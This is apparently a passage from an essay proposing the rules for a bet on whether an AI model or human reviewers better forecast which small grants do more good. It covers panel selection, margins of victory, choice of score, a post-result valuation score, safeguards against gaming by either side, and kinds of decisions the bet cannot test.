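A bet can stall before it starts if the two sides can't agree on evaluators. Rootclaim, a group that publishes probabilities for disputed claims, offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusions before a panel that both sides accepted. One such bet had been stuck on the selection of judges for a year, according to a passage quoted on the wiki page *Peter Miller*. In the bet proposed here, each side would strike names from a common list within 30 days, and the organiser would draw the seven evaluators and two substitutes at random from the remaining names.

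Under the written standard, evaluators choose the project whose results so far have done more good, after subtracting any harm, for everyone affected. They may not count effort, good intentions, future promise or how likely success seemed at the start. Counting future promise would make the verdict partly another forecast. The standard doesn't define "good", so both sides of the bet have to accept the values of whoever is on the panel. A more detailed standard would depend less on the panel's values but could produce verdicts that nobody believes. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* warns that a technicality on Metaculus sometimes overrides an answer most people find clear.

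Some pairs will drop out. Metaculus calls a question "ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, and "annuls" it when the facts are clear but a key assumption did not hold. The bet can drop a pair in either case, but it must not drop one because a project failed. If a project closes down and stops answering letters, the researchers describe what it achieved before then.

### The margin

Pairs on which the judges agree can't separate them, so the difference between their scores is

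difference = (disputed pairs the model won − disputed pairs the reviewers won) ÷ all pairs

If the judges disagree on a fifth of the pairs, there are 130 disputes. Suppose the model wins 60 and the reviewers 70. The difference is −10 ÷ 650, or −1.5 points, and the range extends 1.96 × √130 ÷ 650, or 3.4 points, on either side, so its lower end is just above −5 points. The AI side therefore wins the bet if the model wins at least 60 of the 130 disputes, and the human side wins if the model wins 53 or fewer. For anything in between, both sides get their stakes back. These cut-offs assume that the pairs are independent. If verdicts on one funder's pairs tend to go the same way, the range must be wider.

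The rule treats the two sides nearly equally. If the model is exactly as good as the reviewers, its side wins about 83% of the time and loses about 2%. If the model is really 5 points worse, the human side wins about 80% of the time and loses about 3%. Halfway between, each side wins about 30% of the time, and otherwise neither wins. The Long Now Foundation's rules would not allow this arrangement, since they require a winner and treat the stakes as donations from the start. But near that halfway point, luck would mostly decide who won if the bet had to have a winner, so the two sides should hold the stakes in a fund of their own.

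The judges may disagree on more than a fifth of the pairs. The organiser can count the disagreements as soon as the judges have submitted their forecasts, and add pairs until the total reaches 3,136 times the share on which they disagree. She does this before any results exist, so the extra pairs favour neither side.

With 130 disputes, auditing only a quarter of the undisputed pairs means the panel rules on 260 pairs instead of 650. If each of its seven members spends half an hour on each pair, that takes 910 hours in total instead of 2,275. The organiser can still estimate how often the reviewers agree with the panel overall by counting each audited undisputed pair four times. If that rate were near 50%, a coin toss would also be "about as reliable" as a reviewer. If it were above 90%, a judge scoring 5 points lower could make 50% more mistakes.

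The second panel checks whether the verdicts depend on who sits on the first. If two panels give the same answer on 70% of disputed pairs and their errors are independent, each matches the verdict of a very large panel about 82% of the time. A 5-point margin in agreement with a panel then corresponds to about 8 points in true accuracy. Both sides should know this before they sign.

The clause on very large gaps is for readers who take "about as reliable" to cover serious mistakes. With 13 disputes with gaps that large, the model would have to lose at least ten to trigger the clause, which would happen to an equally good judge about one time in 20. A pool of small grants will contain few such disputes, so the clause can catch only a glaring weakness.

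### Which score should decide it?

The draft counts correct choices. It could instead use the squared error of each judge's estimates, or add up the value of the projects each judge chose. Suppose three projects turn out to be worth 1, 2 and 100. Three judges estimate the value of each project and pick one project from each of the three possible pairs.

| | Estimates | Pairs right | Total squared error | Value of chosen projects |
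|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge one | 10, 20, 30 | 3 of 3 | 5,305 | 202 |
| Judge two | 4, 3, 90 | 2 of 3 | 110 | 201 |
| Judge three | 1, 61, 60 | 2 of 3 | 5,081 | 104 |

Judge one makes more correct choices than judge two but has a much larger squared error, and the value of their choices is almost the same. Judges two and three make the same number of correct choices, but following judge two produces nearly twice as much value. Judge three has a smaller squared error than judge one, despite preferring the project worth 2 to the one worth 100.

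Squared error suits a client who needs the amounts, for example to set budgets. But it also rewards a judge for guessing the panel's units, and the Optimism votes suggest that people are poor at saying how much better one project is than another. Total value is closest to what a funder cares about, but one project worth 1,000 could decide the bet. Counting correct choices needs only rankings from the panel and gives a steadier result. However, it counts a trivial mistake as much as a terrible one, so the draft has a separate clause for large gaps.

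The organiser should publish a score for the probabilities, even though they don't settle the bet. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* warns against awarding points equal to the probability that a forecaster gave to the correct answer. Someone who is 70% sure would expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points for saying so and 0.70 for claiming certainty. The squared penalty from the random-audit example is a *proper* score, which means that forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probability they believe.

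### A second score for valuation

When the panel has finished but before anyone sees its verdicts, the model and the reviewers read the same descriptions of the results and choose the more valuable project in each pair. Their agreement with the panel is now a valuation score, since they no longer have to predict anything. This is also closer to Barnett's claim about telling valuable outcomes from others. Here are invented figures for one judge and 100 randomly chosen pairs:

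| | Agrees with the panel after reading the results | Disagrees after reading them |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast matched the panel | 60 | 6 |
| Forecast did not match | 22 | 12 |

The judge's forecasts matched the panel's choices in 66 of the 100 pairs, and her valuations matched them in 82. In 22 of the 34 missed forecasts, she agreed with the panel once she knew what had happened, so she had mispredicted the results. In the other 12 she still disagreed, because she values results differently or because the panel's vote was close. In six of the 66 correct forecasts, she would have chosen the other project after seeing the results. A model and a reviewer could tie in the main bet even if one predicts results better and the other values them more as the panel does.

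The valuation score should have its own stake and the same margin. The organiser needs the original model for it, so she should either get the developer's written promise to keep that version available or use a model she can store. If the model disappears anyway, the main bet can still be settled because its forecasts are already sealed. Reviewers may defend their old forecasts, so half the pairs should go to someone who did not forecast them. Comparing the two halves would show how large that effect is.

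### Winning without being right

| How a side could win | What blocks it |
|---|---|
| Choosing pairs that anyone, or nobody, could judge | Random pairing and the limits of 60% and 90% |
| A panel that copies the model's ratings | Sealed forecasts and supervised votes without AI tools |
| Forecasts that steer money to the favoured project | Forecasts collected after the grant and kept sealed |
| Careless or rushed reviewers | Minimum experience, 45 minutes per pair and a bonus |
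| Reporting whichever model or instructions did best | One version and one set of instructions, fixed in advance |
| Guessing that the panel will favour famous teams | Descriptions without names or publicity |
| Claiming victory early | No verdicts until the full two years have passed |
| Wrecking a bet that a side expects to lose | Defeat for a side that breaks the seal or contacts the panel |

Even when the forecasts are sealed, the model can still affect the results. Another funder might consult the same model about which projects deserve more money in the second year, and the projects it recommends would then do better. The researchers should ask later funders whether they used the model, and the organiser should drop any pair where its advice affected the funding. Supervised votes have a similar problem, because evaluators who use AI systems every day may already have been influenced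 by the systems' answers. The organiser could check for this by comparing the votes of heavy users with those of evaluators who rarely use AI.

### Decisions the bet can't cover

The design needs hundreds of comparable decisions with results that people can value after two years. It could be adapted to company mergers by asking which of two completed mergers will turn out better. But it still couldn't show whether either merger should have happened, and there may be too few similar mergers to reach a result. The same problem is worse for a country's decision to join a currency union.

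Two years is also too short for basic research, schooling or climate policy. The panel could value what such projects had achieved by then, and the judges would know they were being asked about that, but a judge who understood the later benefits would get no credit for it. Extending the bet to 20 years would allow time for those benefits, but by then few people would care how a model from 2026 had performed.

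Irreversible decisions are the hardest to include, because one mistake may leave nobody to pay or collect. Bryan Caplan solved this problem by paying first. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) describes giving Greg Colburn $250, which Colburn will repay as $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by January 1, 2030. The bet can be resolved because anyone can check whether people are still alive. A bet on whether an irreversible decision was wise would also require knowing how the rejected option would have turned out, and paying in advance doesn't provide that. A model could win the bet on small grants and still give disastrous advice on an irreversible decision, because none of the 650 pairs would have included one.
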